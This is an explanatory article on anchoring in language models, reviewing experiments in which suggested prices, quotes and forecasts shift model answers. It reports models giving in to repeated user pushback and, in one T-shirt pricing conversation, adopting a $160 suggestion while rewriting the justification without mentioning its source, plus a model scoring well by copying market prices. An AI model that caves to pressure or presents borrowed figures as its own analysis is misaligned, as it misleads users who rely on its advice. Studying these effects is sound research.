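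Most of the remedies that Huang and colleagues tried on two smaller models had little effect on anchoring or increased it. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to think carefully raised its share of anchored questions from 35% to 37%, and letting it revise its answer raised the share to 38%. Adding a useful background fact raised it to 51%. One such fact was that the UK has 27.8 million households, which helps with a question about household waste but also adds another number to the prompt. The most effective remedy was to tell the model to decide how it would judge the answer without a reference value, and then to answer again. This lowered Llama's share to 25%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it reduced anchoring on the comparison questions but increased it on the questions with unrelated numbers, so the overall share stayed at about 40%.

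### One experiment in 2,430 versions

SynAnchors reflects one set of choices about wording, anchors and scoring. Vaccaro, whose index ranged from below zero to above 1, tested how much such choices matter. She combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three sets of background instructions (a human-like persona, an incentive, or neither), three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 versions of the experiment, any of which a researcher could reasonably have published alone.

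A researcher could pick three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a check on the result. Vaccaro uses the spread in results to argue for preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their models, prompts and analysis before collecting data. She takes no position on whether anchoring in models is real.

She reports the overall spread but not how much each choice contributed to it. SynAnchors suggests how much the way a number is presented can matter. A comparison question anchored GPT-4o 37% of the time, and an unrelated statement did so 13% of the time, although the questions and scoring also differed between the two.

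Anchor distance affects the index partly through arithmetic, because the index divides the difference between forecasts by the difference between anchors. Suppose a model's kitchen forecasts are $2,000 higher in the high condition than in the low one by chance alone. With anchors of $20,000 and $45,000, the index is 0.08, which looks like no effect. With anchors of $30,000 and $34,000, the same $2,000 gives an index of 0.5, which looks like a typical human result. If the forecasts are instead $2,000 lower in the high condition, the closer anchors give an index of −0.5, and the forecasts seem to move away from the anchor. Experiments with close anchors therefore need many more repetitions to average out chance differences.

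Rules for excluding answers can also erase an effect. Suppose a model forecasts $32,000 in 88 conversations out of 100 and copies the anchor in the other 12. The average is $33,560 with a $45,000 anchor and $30,560 with a $20,000 one, for an index of 0.12. A rule that drops the highest and lowest 15% of answers, as SynAnchors does, removes every copied figure and brings the index to 0. Such a rule makes sense if the extreme answers are garbled output, but here it hides the fact that 12 users got their own number back instead of a forecast.

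### The same number, labelled random or reliable

Giving a model the same number with different labels can separate the effect of an irrelevant anchor from that of apparent evidence. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports such an experiment on recent models. Jhang published the plan in October 2026, before the main round of data collection. The nearest precedent that Jhang cites is AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and places them in different parts of the prompt.

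Jhang reused SynAnchors questions but rejected 24 of the 60 comparison items. Nineteen had no factual answer, often because they asked about preferences or bargaining. Three others were ambiguous, and two had doubtful "true" values. The main test used 30 of the remaining questions and 20 new ones. The anchors were the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. In one version, the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Another version attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source".

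The high anchor is 2.25 times the low one on every question, so Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, which measure proportional differences:

index = [ln(answer after high anchor) − ln(answer after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 1 means the answers also differ by a factor of 2.25, and an index of 0 means they don't differ.

With the random label, the average index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that ran with its reasoning switched off. Qwen3-8B's answers therefore followed the numbers almost completely, even though the prompt described them as random.

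The models also differed in how they responded to the random and reliable labels. The figures labeled "reliable" were wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that ignored them may have had a better estimate of its own. A stronger response to the reliable label therefore shows that a model is sensitive to the stated source, but not that its answers are more accurate.

### Five estimates instead of one

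Jhang also asked every question in a second format. The model gave five estimates with weights adding up to 1, and Jhang took the weighted average. The idea comes from research on people, which found that averaging several guesses from one person can be more accurate than using a single guess. A person can make those guesses weeks apart, but the model writes all five in one response, with the earlier ones in its context as it writes the later ones.

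The table gives the results with the random label. The last column shows the index as the typical ratio between answers after the high and low anchors.

| Model | Format | Anchoring index | High-anchor answers ÷ low-anchor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | One answer | 0.95 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Five weighted estimates | 0.34 | 1.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | One answer | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Five weighted estimates | 0.20 | 1.17 |

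The format removed most of the anchor's pull on the most affected model and added some to a model that had shown almost none. This may be because a model that would otherwise copy the anchor has to write down other values too, while a model that would otherwise ignore the anchor includes it as one of five possibilities. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and Jhang treats both changes as descriptive results, not confirmed effects.

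A separate experiment found that asking for weights makes the estimates themselves less accurate. Four other model set-ups solved probability problems with exact answers. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points when they gave one answer, 7.8 when they gave several estimates, and 10.5 when they also had to weight them. Replacing the models' weights with equal ones afterwards changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the extra error came from asking for weights, not from how the estimates were averaged. When the models worked through the arithmetic in a few short steps, the error fell to 0.8 points.

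Getting a model to stop repeating numbers from the prompt doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When the same four models had to answer on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, the share of responses that repeated a percentage from the problem fell from 31% to under 1%, but the average error rose by 6.8 points. The percentages in those problems were relevant, unlike a random anchor. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a remedy for anchoring only by whether the user's number disappears from the answer.

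### From facts to forecasts

Most of these questions have known answers, and a model that has learned the answer can give it regardless of the anchor. It can't have learned the final bill for a kitchen that a builder hasn't started, so an irrelevant number will probably shift a forecast more than an answer to a factual question.

Jhang's pilot round gives this argument some support. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had memorized so many of the true answers that Jhang withdrew their anchoring results from the formal tests. The small index for GPT-6.1 Sol may therefore reflect its memory more than its judgment. Work on smaller models also supports the argument. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found more anchoring in Llama and Qwen models when their confidence was low, and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) notes that this holds even when a model's answer is accurate.

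But the same check did not flag Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, and the random number still hardly moved them. In the formal tests, neither model's index was significantly above zero. So a model that doesn't know the answer won't necessarily follow a nearby number. This evidence is limited, because the pilot had only ten questions and a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The rise in gpt-oss's index from 0.04 to 0.20 also suggests that its resistance depends on how the answer is requested.

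Another problem with the argument is that it equates a missing answer with low confidence. A model can be quite confident in a $32,000 forecast based on the usual cost of cabinets, countertops and labor. Owusu and Feldman found that confident but wrong models resisted anchors just as well as models that were right. A forecast that doesn't move toward the user's number may therefore reflect misplaced confidence instead of good information, and a model that resists a random number for that reason may also resist a good quote.

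The less certain a model is about its forecast, the more weight it should give to evidence such as a quote, which complicates any test with realistic numbers. If the standard deviation of the baseline kitchen forecast doubles from $6,000 to $12,000, the proper weight for a quote with a $9,000 error rises from 0.31 to 0.64, while the weight for a random number stays at 0. Finding that quotes move forecasts more than they move answers about existing facts therefore does not by itself show that forecasts are more open to unwarranted influence. The cleanest comparison would present random numbers with questions about future costs and questions about existing facts, choosing the two sets so that the model is equally uncertain about both.

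A pricing task in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a 2025 study, is somewhat closer to the kitchen example. Irrelevant numbers produced an index of 0.13 in GPT-4o and 0.06 in GPT-4.5. The other models gave identical prices under every condition. This may mean that those models are resistant to irrelevant numbers, or that the price was easy to determine, in which case the task resembles a factual question more than a forecast.

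In the kitchen example, the size of the shift would depend heavily on which model the user has. A $45,000 quote is 2.25 times a $20,000 budget, the same ratio as between Jhang's anchors. If the one-answer results carried over and the forecasts centered on $30,000, Qwen3-8B would forecast about $20,400 after the low number and $44,000 after the high one, while gpt-oss-120b would forecast about $29,500 and $30,500. Whether the number is high or low may also matter. Owusu and Feldman found that high anchors moved models more than low ones did, but the software professionals who read about a customer's expectations moved much further toward the low figure than toward the high one.

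Those calculations assume that the model treats the user's number the same way it treats a number labelled random. But a user who writes "my budget is $20,000" doesn't label it that way, so a model that can ignore a random number may still use the budget in its forecast, even though the budget may be just as uninformative about the cost.

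## Experiments with a suggested price

In a real request, the user usually gives some reason to take a number seriously, such as that a manager, a builder or a consultant proposed it. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef of McGill University measured how far such a number moves a model's answer. They asked models what a company should charge for a new T-shirt and collected more than 350,000 answers. The request is much like the kitchen example, except that the model recommends a price the seller can choose instead of forecasting a renovation cost that the user can't choose.

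### The T-shirt experiment

The prompt asked the model to act as a senior pricing strategist and described a premium cotton T-shirt that a company was about to sell online. Each shirt cost $12 to make, and the company wanted to keep at least 50–60% of the price after paying for production. Advertising would cost $25–40 for each new customer. The prompt also listed competitors' prices: $10–35 for fast fashion, $40–95 for premium basics (this shirt's category) and $100–180 for luxury basics. The company had no sales data, so there was no single correct answer among the many defensible prices.

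The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. To get baselines, they first asked each model 1,000 times without suggesting a price. Haiku 4.5 recommended $63.71 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini $56.97. In other runs, they added a sentence after the brief saying that someone had suggested a certain figure as the right price. They used seven sources for the suggestion and eight figures, and ran each combination 300 times per model.

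The eight suggested prices included the model's own usual answer ($65 for Haiku 4.5 and $58 for GPT-5.4 Mini) and four prices about 20% and 55% above and below it. The other three, $10, $160 and $1,000, were the same for both models and much harder to justify.

The table gives the average shift across all seven sources and the resulting pull. For example, the $78 suggestion was $14.29 above Haiku 4.5's baseline and moved its average answer by $6.41, a pull of 0.45.

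| Price suggested to Haiku 4.5 | Average shift | Pull | Price suggested to GPT-5.4 Mini | Average shift | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 0.02 | $10 | −$5.26 | 0.11 |
| $30 | −$4.35 | 0.13 | $26 | −$8.30 | 0.27 |
| $52 | −$5.38 | 0.46 | $47 | −$4.51 | 0.45 |
| $65 | +$0.49 | – | $58 | +$3.55 | – |
| $78 | +$6.41 | 0.45 | $70 | +$11.42 | 0.88 |
| $100 | +$5.40 | 0.15 | $90 | +$17.76 | 0.54 |
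| $160 | +$5.20 | 0.05 | $160 | +$12.74 | 0.12 |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | less than 0.01 | $1,000 | +$5.55 | 0.01 |

The pull means little for $65 and $58 because those prices are so close to the baselines that even a tiny shift would produce a large value.

### Why plausible numbers do the most damage

The shift in dollars is the pull multiplied by the distance. If the pull had stayed constant, like the weight in the weighting formula, a suggestion of $160 would have raised Haiku 4.5's answer by about $43. It raised the answer by only $5.20, because the pull fell faster than the distance grew. GPT-5.4 Mini's shift kept growing up to $90 and then shrank. Both models therefore gave less weight to prices that were hard to reconcile with the brief, as a good adviser should when a figure is probably a mistake.

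Largely ignoring absurd suggestions protects users mainly from errors they would have noticed anyway, since nobody would have believed a recommendation of $1,000 for a T-shirt. The largest shifts came from suggestions of $78 and $90, which produced average recommendations of about $70 and $75. All of these prices fall within the brief's range for premium basics, so a manager who gets such an answer has no reason to suspect it. GPT-5.4 Mini's average also rose slightly, to about $62.50, when the prompt said someone had proposed $1,000, and that answer looks normal too.

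GPT-5.4 Mini's average rose by $3.55 even when the suggested price was its own usual $58, so mentioning any suggestion seems to have raised its answers a little. This rise accounts for part of the model's 0.88 pull toward $70. The anchoring index cancels out a constant rise by comparing the answers after two different suggestions. The index is 0.69 for GPT-5.4 Mini, using $47 and $70, and 0.45 for Haiku 4.5, using $52 and $78.

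GPT-5.4 Mini repeated the $70 suggestion exactly in just 7% of runs, but 85% of its answers were within $2 of it, so counting only exact copies would have missed most of the effect. When the suggestion came from the consulting firm McKinsey, 99% of answers were within $2, and their standard deviation fell from $5.35 to $0.80. A user who repeated the question as a check would have got almost the same price every time and could easily have taken the agreement as a sign of reliability.

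The kitchen's $45,000 quote is 41% above the $32,000 baseline, so it falls between the 20% and 55% steps in this experiment. If the results carried over from prices to renovation costs, the pull would be between 0.15 and 0.45 for Haiku 4.5 and between 0.54 and 0.88 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The proper weight for a builder whose quotes have a $9,000 error was 0.31, so Haiku 4.5 could be about right, while GPT-5.4 Mini would give the quote far too much weight.

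### Who suggested the price

The seven sources were an intern, a colleague, the user's manager, an unnamed consulting firm, McKinsey, a "previous analysis" and another language model. The table shows the pull for five of them when the suggestion was about 20% below or above each model's usual answer.

| Source | Haiku 4.5, $52 | Haiku 4.5, $78 | GPT-5.4 Mini, $47 | GPT-5.4 Mini, $70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
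| Intern | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Manager | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| McKinsey | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Previous analysis | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Another language model | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Most of this ordering is reasonable. Consultants hired to advise on prices have probably studied the market, and an intern may not have. Another language model has probably learned from much the same text, so its figure adds little. But at a suggested price of $70, GPT-5.4 Mini barely distinguished between sources, and an intern's suggestion shifted its answer as far as McKinsey's. At $90, McKinsey's suggestion shifted the answer by $21 and the intern's by $13. At $160, the intern had slightly more influence than McKinsey.

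The "previous analysis" most closely resembles what users often write, such as "I was told it would be about $45,000". The prompt gave no author, method or date for it, but citing it shifted Haiku 4.5's forecast about as much as citing McKinsey did at $78, and more than citing the manager did at both prices. A vague reference to earlier work can evidently shift a forecast as much as a well-known name.

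A model also can't check whether McKinsey said anything. Shapira and colleagues gave models an answer either directly from a lookup tool or through a user who said the tool had given it. The user's report moved most of the models nearly as much as the tool's own answer did. So when a user shares a builder's quote, their description of the builder may affect the forecast about as much as the builder's actual record.

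A manager's suggestion raises a different problem, because a manager may have the authority to set the price without knowing much about the market. GPT-5.4 Mini recommended exactly $58 in 59% of runs without a suggestion, 82% when the manager suggested it, and 45% when McKinsey did. The model may have treated the manager's price partly as an instruction, as it might treat a budget limit, but the experiment can't separate this from treating the price as evidence. When an intern suggested $58, only 46% of the answers matched and the average rose to $63.04, so the model moved away from a price it usually recommended without a suggestion.

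The preference for experts also appears on questions with known answers. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes/no questions and told them that up to nine friends, experts or language models had chosen the same answer. That answer was correct half the time, regardless of the source. When the wrong answer came from nine experts, the models repeated it 37% to 64% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 16% to 39% when it came from nine language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models. The models would have given some of those wrong answers anyway, but that doesn't explain the gap between the sources.

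In a second experiment, models were given conflicting answers from a person and a language model. When the disagreement led a model to change its original answer, it sided with the person in 81% to 95% of cases if the person was an expert, but in 28% to 40% if the person was a friend. A builder is presumably an expert on kitchens, so calling the $45,000 "a builder's quote" may increase its influence whether or not this builder's quotes are accurate.

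### Challenging an answer the model has already given

Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tested what happens when the user mentions a price only after the model has answered. They used conversations in which the model had made a recommendation without any suggestion, excluding those in which it had already chosen the price they were about to propose. The user then asked whether the model was sure and said that an intern, McKinsey or another source had suggested a different price. If the model didn't adopt that exact price, the user challenged it up to four more times, asking whether it was "really sure" and noting that they had already mentioned the suggestion.

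| Price suggested to Haiku 4.5 | Adopted after one challenge | Adopted after up to five | Price suggested to GPT-5.4 Mini | Adopted after one challenge | Adopted after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 13% | $10 | 0% | 0% |
| $30 | 84% | over 99% | $26 | 0% | 4% |
| $52 | over 99% | 100% | $47 | 26% | 69% |
| $65 | over 99% | 100% | $58 | 66% | 93% |
| $78 | 98% | 100% | $70 | 32% | 68% |
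| $100 | 64% | 99% | $90 | 1% | 11% |
| $160 | 13% | 83% | $160 | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | $1,000 | 0% | 0% |

A single challenge led Haiku 4.5 to adopt each of the three most plausible prices in at least 97% of conversations, and $30 in 84%. By the brief's numbers, a $30 price leaves $18 after production costs, which meets the company's margin target but is less than the $25 to $40 it would spend to attract each new customer.

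The model also changed its justification along with the price. In one conversation, Haiku 4.5 first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for premium basics. After the user said that an intern had suggested $160, the model switched to exactly $160, reclassified the shirt as luxury and cited the 92.5% of the price that the company would keep after production. It described the higher price as riskier for a new brand, but wrote that $48 would make a distinctive product look ordinary. The 92.5% is correct for a shirt that costs $12 to make and sells for $160, but it isn't evidence that people would buy the shirt at that price. The model did not mention the intern in its new justification, so anyone who read only that would think the price came from an analysis of the product.

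Haiku 4.5 resisted $10 much more than $160. The brief makes $10 much easier to reject, although Cohen and Hage-Youssef describe the two prices as equally indefensible. At $10 the company would lose $2 on every shirt before paying for advertising. At $160 it would make a large profit on every sale, and the price is within the brief's own range for luxury basics, so the model could justify it by reclassifying the shirt as a luxury basic. In a renovation, a quote that is too high is similarly easy to justify with better cabinets or old wiring. A model might resist a budget that wouldn't cover the appliances as much as it resisted the $10 shirt, but it probably wouldn't if the budget were only somewhat too low.

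The repeated challenges provide the study's clearest evidence of unwarranted influence. The user's first mention of McKinsey's price gives the model new information that may deserve some weight. The later messages only repeat the price, explicitly, so they should have almost no further effect. Yet they raised adoption of the $160 price from 13% to 83%. The model's extra chances to change its answer don't fully explain this increase, because five messages with the same 13% chance of success would have produced about 49% adoption.

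### The same timing protected one model

Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a challenge moves both models much more than the same suggestion made beforehand. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the rate of exact copies supports this, rising from 7% to 32% at $70, but the average prices in the study's appendix support the opposite conclusion.

| Model and suggestion | Pull when the suggestion came first | Pull after one challenge |
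|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, $78 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Haiku 4.5, $100 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, $70 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, $90 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

When GPT-5.4 Mini was given the $70 suggestion before answering, it answered close to $70 in most runs. When it was given the suggestion after answering, it usually either switched to exactly $70 or kept its original price. In the conversations where it did not switch, its price averaged about $56.50, practically the same as the baseline. Answering first therefore kept the suggestion from changing this model's price in most conversations, but it made Haiku 4.5 far more susceptible to the suggestion.

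Haiku 4.5's answers also split into two groups, according to the researchers, one at the suggested price and the other near the original recommendation. The split seems to have been less clean, since after one challenge with $100, the conversations that did not adopt that price still averaged about $74, some $10 above the baseline.

The source's influence changed too. Haiku 4.5 adopted each of the three most plausible prices in at least 94% of conversations regardless of the source, but its adoption rate for $100 ranged from 43% when an intern suggested it to 90% when it came from the previous analysis. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had treated all sources alike when the $70 suggestion came first, now adopted $70 in 15% of conversations when the source was an intern and 67% when it was McKinsey. By the end of the five rounds, these figures had risen to about 36% and 96%.

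The contrast between the two models resembles two tendencies that Kumaran and colleagues found together in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Those models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, but they also became more confident in an answer once they had chosen it, which made them less likely to change it. Which tendency is stronger may depend on the model and on how the user phrases the challenge.

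Mentioning the number later has one advantage, even with a model like Haiku 4.5. A user who asks about the kitchen before bringing up the $45,000 quote sees the $32,000 forecast first. If the model then switches to $45,000, the user can tell that its answer changed and ask what new information about the kitchen the quote provided.

### The doubt and the number

CRA's *Confirmation bias in LLM pricing recommendations* (2026), a summary on the website of a consulting firm where Cohen works, attributes Haiku 4.5's reversals to a simple challenge like "Are you sure?" But every challenge in Cohen and Hage-Youssef's experiment also named a price, so their results can't show how much the user's doubt contributed.

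Other experiments suggest that a model changes its answer mainly because the user names a different one. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had small open-weight models answer short factual questions and then varied the user's reply. The user asked again, agreed, said the model was wrong, or supplied an answer with or without saying the model was wrong. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. Supplying a plausible wrong answer led the models to abandon many correct answers.

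Tran also examined 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once. Asking again until the fifth turn corrected only two of them, while supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. When the user said the model was wrong without offering an alternative, its answers became less stable but did not shift in any particular direction.

Questioning a model's answer can make it less accurate even when the user suggests no alternative. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two very small models with four kinds of pushback, including a bare "Are you sure?" and an emotional appeal. Across the four, the models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in about 42% of conversations, but corrected a wrong answer in only about 13%. Users therefore learn little about a forecast by asking whether the model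 is sure, because it may abandon a right answer and will probably keep a wrong one.

Timing seems to have its own effect, though its direction varies. SycEval, a benchmark, reported that models give in more often to objections made before they answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the benchmark and found that the early objections always named an alternative answer, while the milder late ones did not. Adding the alternative to the late objections made models adopt it 14 to 49 percentage points more often across five tests.

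When the user named an alternative in both versions, the models gave in more often after answering than before in three of the five tests, by 14 to 33 percentage points. Those tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, gave in 20 points more often before answering in a multiple-choice test and showed no clear difference with free-form answers. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini differ in the same way, so a benchmark that tests only one timing could rank two models in the wrong order for users who name an alternative at the other time.

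The T-shirt experiment changed the instructions as well as the timing. The initial prompt told the model to work carefully through costs, competitors and customers' willingness to pay. The challenge did not repeat this and asked only for a price, a confidence score and a short justification. Haiku 4.5 may therefore have given in partly because nothing prompted it to do the analysis again. Even the position of a formatting instruction can matter. When Gupta and colleagues moved such an instruction from the challenge to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19 points more often and Qwen3-4B 8 points less often.

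### Vaguer briefs and missing confidence scores

Cohen and Hage-Youssef repeated the first part of their experiment with two less informative briefs. One replaced exact figures with ranges, such as a production cost of $9–15 instead of $12. The other left out the margin target and the cost of attracting customers. Both kept the competitors' prices, which are probably the best guide to what the shirt should cost.

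The baselines changed by no more than about $2. For Haiku 4.5, the pull toward the suggestions about 20% above and below its usual answer rose from about 0.45 with the full brief to between 0.47 and 0.52 with the less detailed ones. GPT-5.4 Mini's pull toward $47 rose from 0.45 to 0.65, while its pull toward $70 stayed slightly below the original 0.88. Haiku 4.5 also copied suggestions exactly more often. It repeated the $78 suggestion in 27% of runs without the margin and advertising figures, compared with 15% with the full brief.

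The researchers take this as a sign that extra information alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The results are consistent with that, but they provide little evidence of unwarranted influence, because a suggested price should have somewhat more influence when the baseline estimate is less certain. The researchers also tested only the effect of removing information from a good brief. A user who writes two lines about a kitchen gives the model much less information than either of the poorer briefs did.

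In principle, users could tell from a confidence score that a suggestion had changed the answer. Cohen and Hage-Youssef's prompt required a score from 0 to 100 with every recommendation, including those that followed a challenge. They conclude that a model may express equal confidence in a revised recommendation, but they report no figures for these scores in their results or appendix tables. They have published their data, so other researchers could check the claim.

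Tran measured how stated confidence changes during a conversation. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell as the user kept writing, even when the share of correct answers stayed the same or rose. The probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer often increased. The pattern was mostly specific to this model, but it shows that lower stated confidence after a challenge may reflect the length of the conversation more than new doubt about the answer.

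### One shirt and two small models

The large number of runs makes the averages precise, but every run involved the same T-shirt and one of two small models, and both companies now offer much more capable ones. Because the T-shirt has no true price, the experiment also can't show whether a suggestion made the advice better or worse. If McKinsey had really recommended $78, a shift toward $78 might well have been an improvement. Renovations with known final bills would be a better test, because researchers could compare each forecast's error with and without the builder's quote.

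The choice of models may also make the problem look more general than it is. Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested a third model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but dropped it after the first part of the experiment. They found its answers somewhat unreliable and incoherent, and report that it hardly responded to the suggested price or its source. The published tables don't include its results, so readers can't tell whether its prices were reasonable, which would make it the most independent adviser of the three, or so erratic that the lack of a response means little.

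There is some independent evidence that the model resists this kind of pressure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, found that a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash was the most robust when the prompt stated a wrong answer. It accepted the wrong answer in its reasoning 31% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5.4 Mini, the most susceptible. In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, where five models set the launch price of a smartwatch, Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of three whose prices never changed. The T-shirt results are therefore good evidence of how two models behaved, but a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is.

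### When two models bargain

Suggested prices also matter when a model negotiates. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from real online listings. Each seller and buyer had a target price. In one condition, the seller received no special instructions. In another, the researchers told the seller to open above its target, and in a third they also warned the buyer that the seller would do this. They ran 322 negotiations per condition and gave the models random personality traits, which had no clear relation to the results.

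They scored each deal by the seller's utility:

utility = (final price − seller's minimum) ÷ (seller's target − seller's minimum)

They set the minimum 30% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. The final price's position between the two targets is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × utility, where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's.

| Model playing both roles | No special instructions | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
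|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

The high opening raised the final price by 26% to 44% of the gap between the targets. A warning helped the buyers, but in every pair the price stayed well above its original level. GPT-4o buyers gave slightly higher satisfaction ratings when the seller opened high. In 32 of 50 sampled negotiations, the ratings were higher even though the buyers had paid more. People can react the same way after talking a seller down from an inflated price.

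Reasoning models did better as buyers, but not in every condition. Without a warning, the high opening price cost o1 28% of the gap, about the same as GPT-4o's 27%. With a warning, the cost fell to 14% for o1 and 22% for GPT-4o. QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, lost 18% without a warning and nothing with one, while Qwen2.5 lost 29% and 14%. Because QwQ and Qwen2.5 are the same size, this is better evidence for the value of reasoning than the SynAnchors results, in which the reasoning models were also among the largest. Still, the extra training may have made QwQ a better negotiator in general, since it also got lower prices when the seller had no special instructions.

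The high opening may not explain the whole increase. In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, the seller without the instruction to start high opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. The seller with that instruction opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The final price rose by $300, although the opening rose by only $200, so the anchor would not explain the full increase even if all $200 carried over to the final price. The instruction may also have made the seller bargain harder throughout. A better test would fix the opening offer and leave the seller's other instructions unchanged.

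A buyer may also agree to a higher price without misjudging what the item is worth, because the seller can refuse to sell and the buyer wants a deal. A model advising on the cost of the kitchen has no such reason to compromise, since the cost doesn't depend on whether the model and the builder agree. Raising its forecast from $32,000 to $38,500, halfway to the builder's quote, wouldn't make the forecast fairer. Researchers could test whether an opening offer changes a model's judgment as well as its bid by asking the buyer for a private estimate of the item's value before and after the seller names a price.

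## Forecasting contests in which models see human forecasts

Questions in a forecasting contest eventually have known answers, unlike the T-shirt pricing task, so researchers can check whether seeing someone else's number made a forecast more accurate. In some contests, the prompt includes a human forecast with a strong record, so a model may be right to move most of the way toward it.

### ForecastBench and the Brier score

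The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest in which language models give probabilities for future events. A round of 500 yes/no questions takes place every two weeks, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025). Half are market questions, taken from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or submit forecasts. One asked whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from published statistics. One of these asked whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher a year later.

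On a betting site, the price of a bet that pays $1 if an event happens can be read as a probability, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance. For sites without betting, ForecastBench uses the users' combined forecast instead. In ForecastBench's baseline competition, models answer market questions without seeing the price or combined forecast. In its tournament, the prompt can include that figure, and entrants may also use web searches and other tools.

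The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast therefore scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Copying a price that is usually right

In the 2025 rankings, GPT-4.5 was the best model on the tournament's market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that it had mostly repeated the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

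The correlation alone would be weak evidence of copying. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Any sensible forecaster would roughly agree with the market on those questions, which raises the correlation. The exact matches are harder to explain that way. Still, none of these figures measures the pull, because we don't know what GPT-4.5 would have forecast without the price.

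Copying scores well because market prices are accurate. Suppose that events with a price of p happen in a share p of cases, and that a model knows nothing the market doesn't. If the model forecasts f, its expected Brier score is

expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the right probability, and the second is the penalty for departing from the price. If the price is 30%, a model that copies it has an expected score of 0.21, and a model that forecasts 50% has an expected score of 0.25. Departing from the price helps only a forecaster who has information that the market lacks. A model can copy the price without such information, so a good score earned by copying is little evidence of the model's own judgment.

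GPT-4.5 could have done better by looking up a newer price, because the supplied prices were typically ten days old when forecasts were due. Dominus calculates an average Brier score of 0.084 for the supplied prices and 0.077 for the prices on the due date, across 3,175 questions with known outcomes.

Copying also hid some of the models' progress. On market questions, the best models' scores improved by 0.015 a year in the tournament but by 0.036 a year in the baseline competition, where they had no price to copy.

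### GPT-4 and Claude 2 after seeing the crowd's forecast

An older experiment recorded each model's forecast before and after it saw a human one. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, used 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. In the second of their two studies, they asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for a range of probabilities and used its midpoint as the forecast. They then gave the model the median human forecast and asked it to revise its answer as it thought appropriate. They also told it that a single forecaster rarely beats the crowd's median, but that crowds are sometimes wrong. Each model answered every question three times.

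| Model | Brier score before | After seeing the human median | Simple average of first forecast and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The paper reports that accuracy improved by between 17% and 28%. But averaging the model's first forecast with the human median worked better than letting the model revise, and the difference was statistically significant for both models. Averaging applies a pull of 0.5 to every question, whereas the models could vary the pull according to their confidence in their own reasoning.

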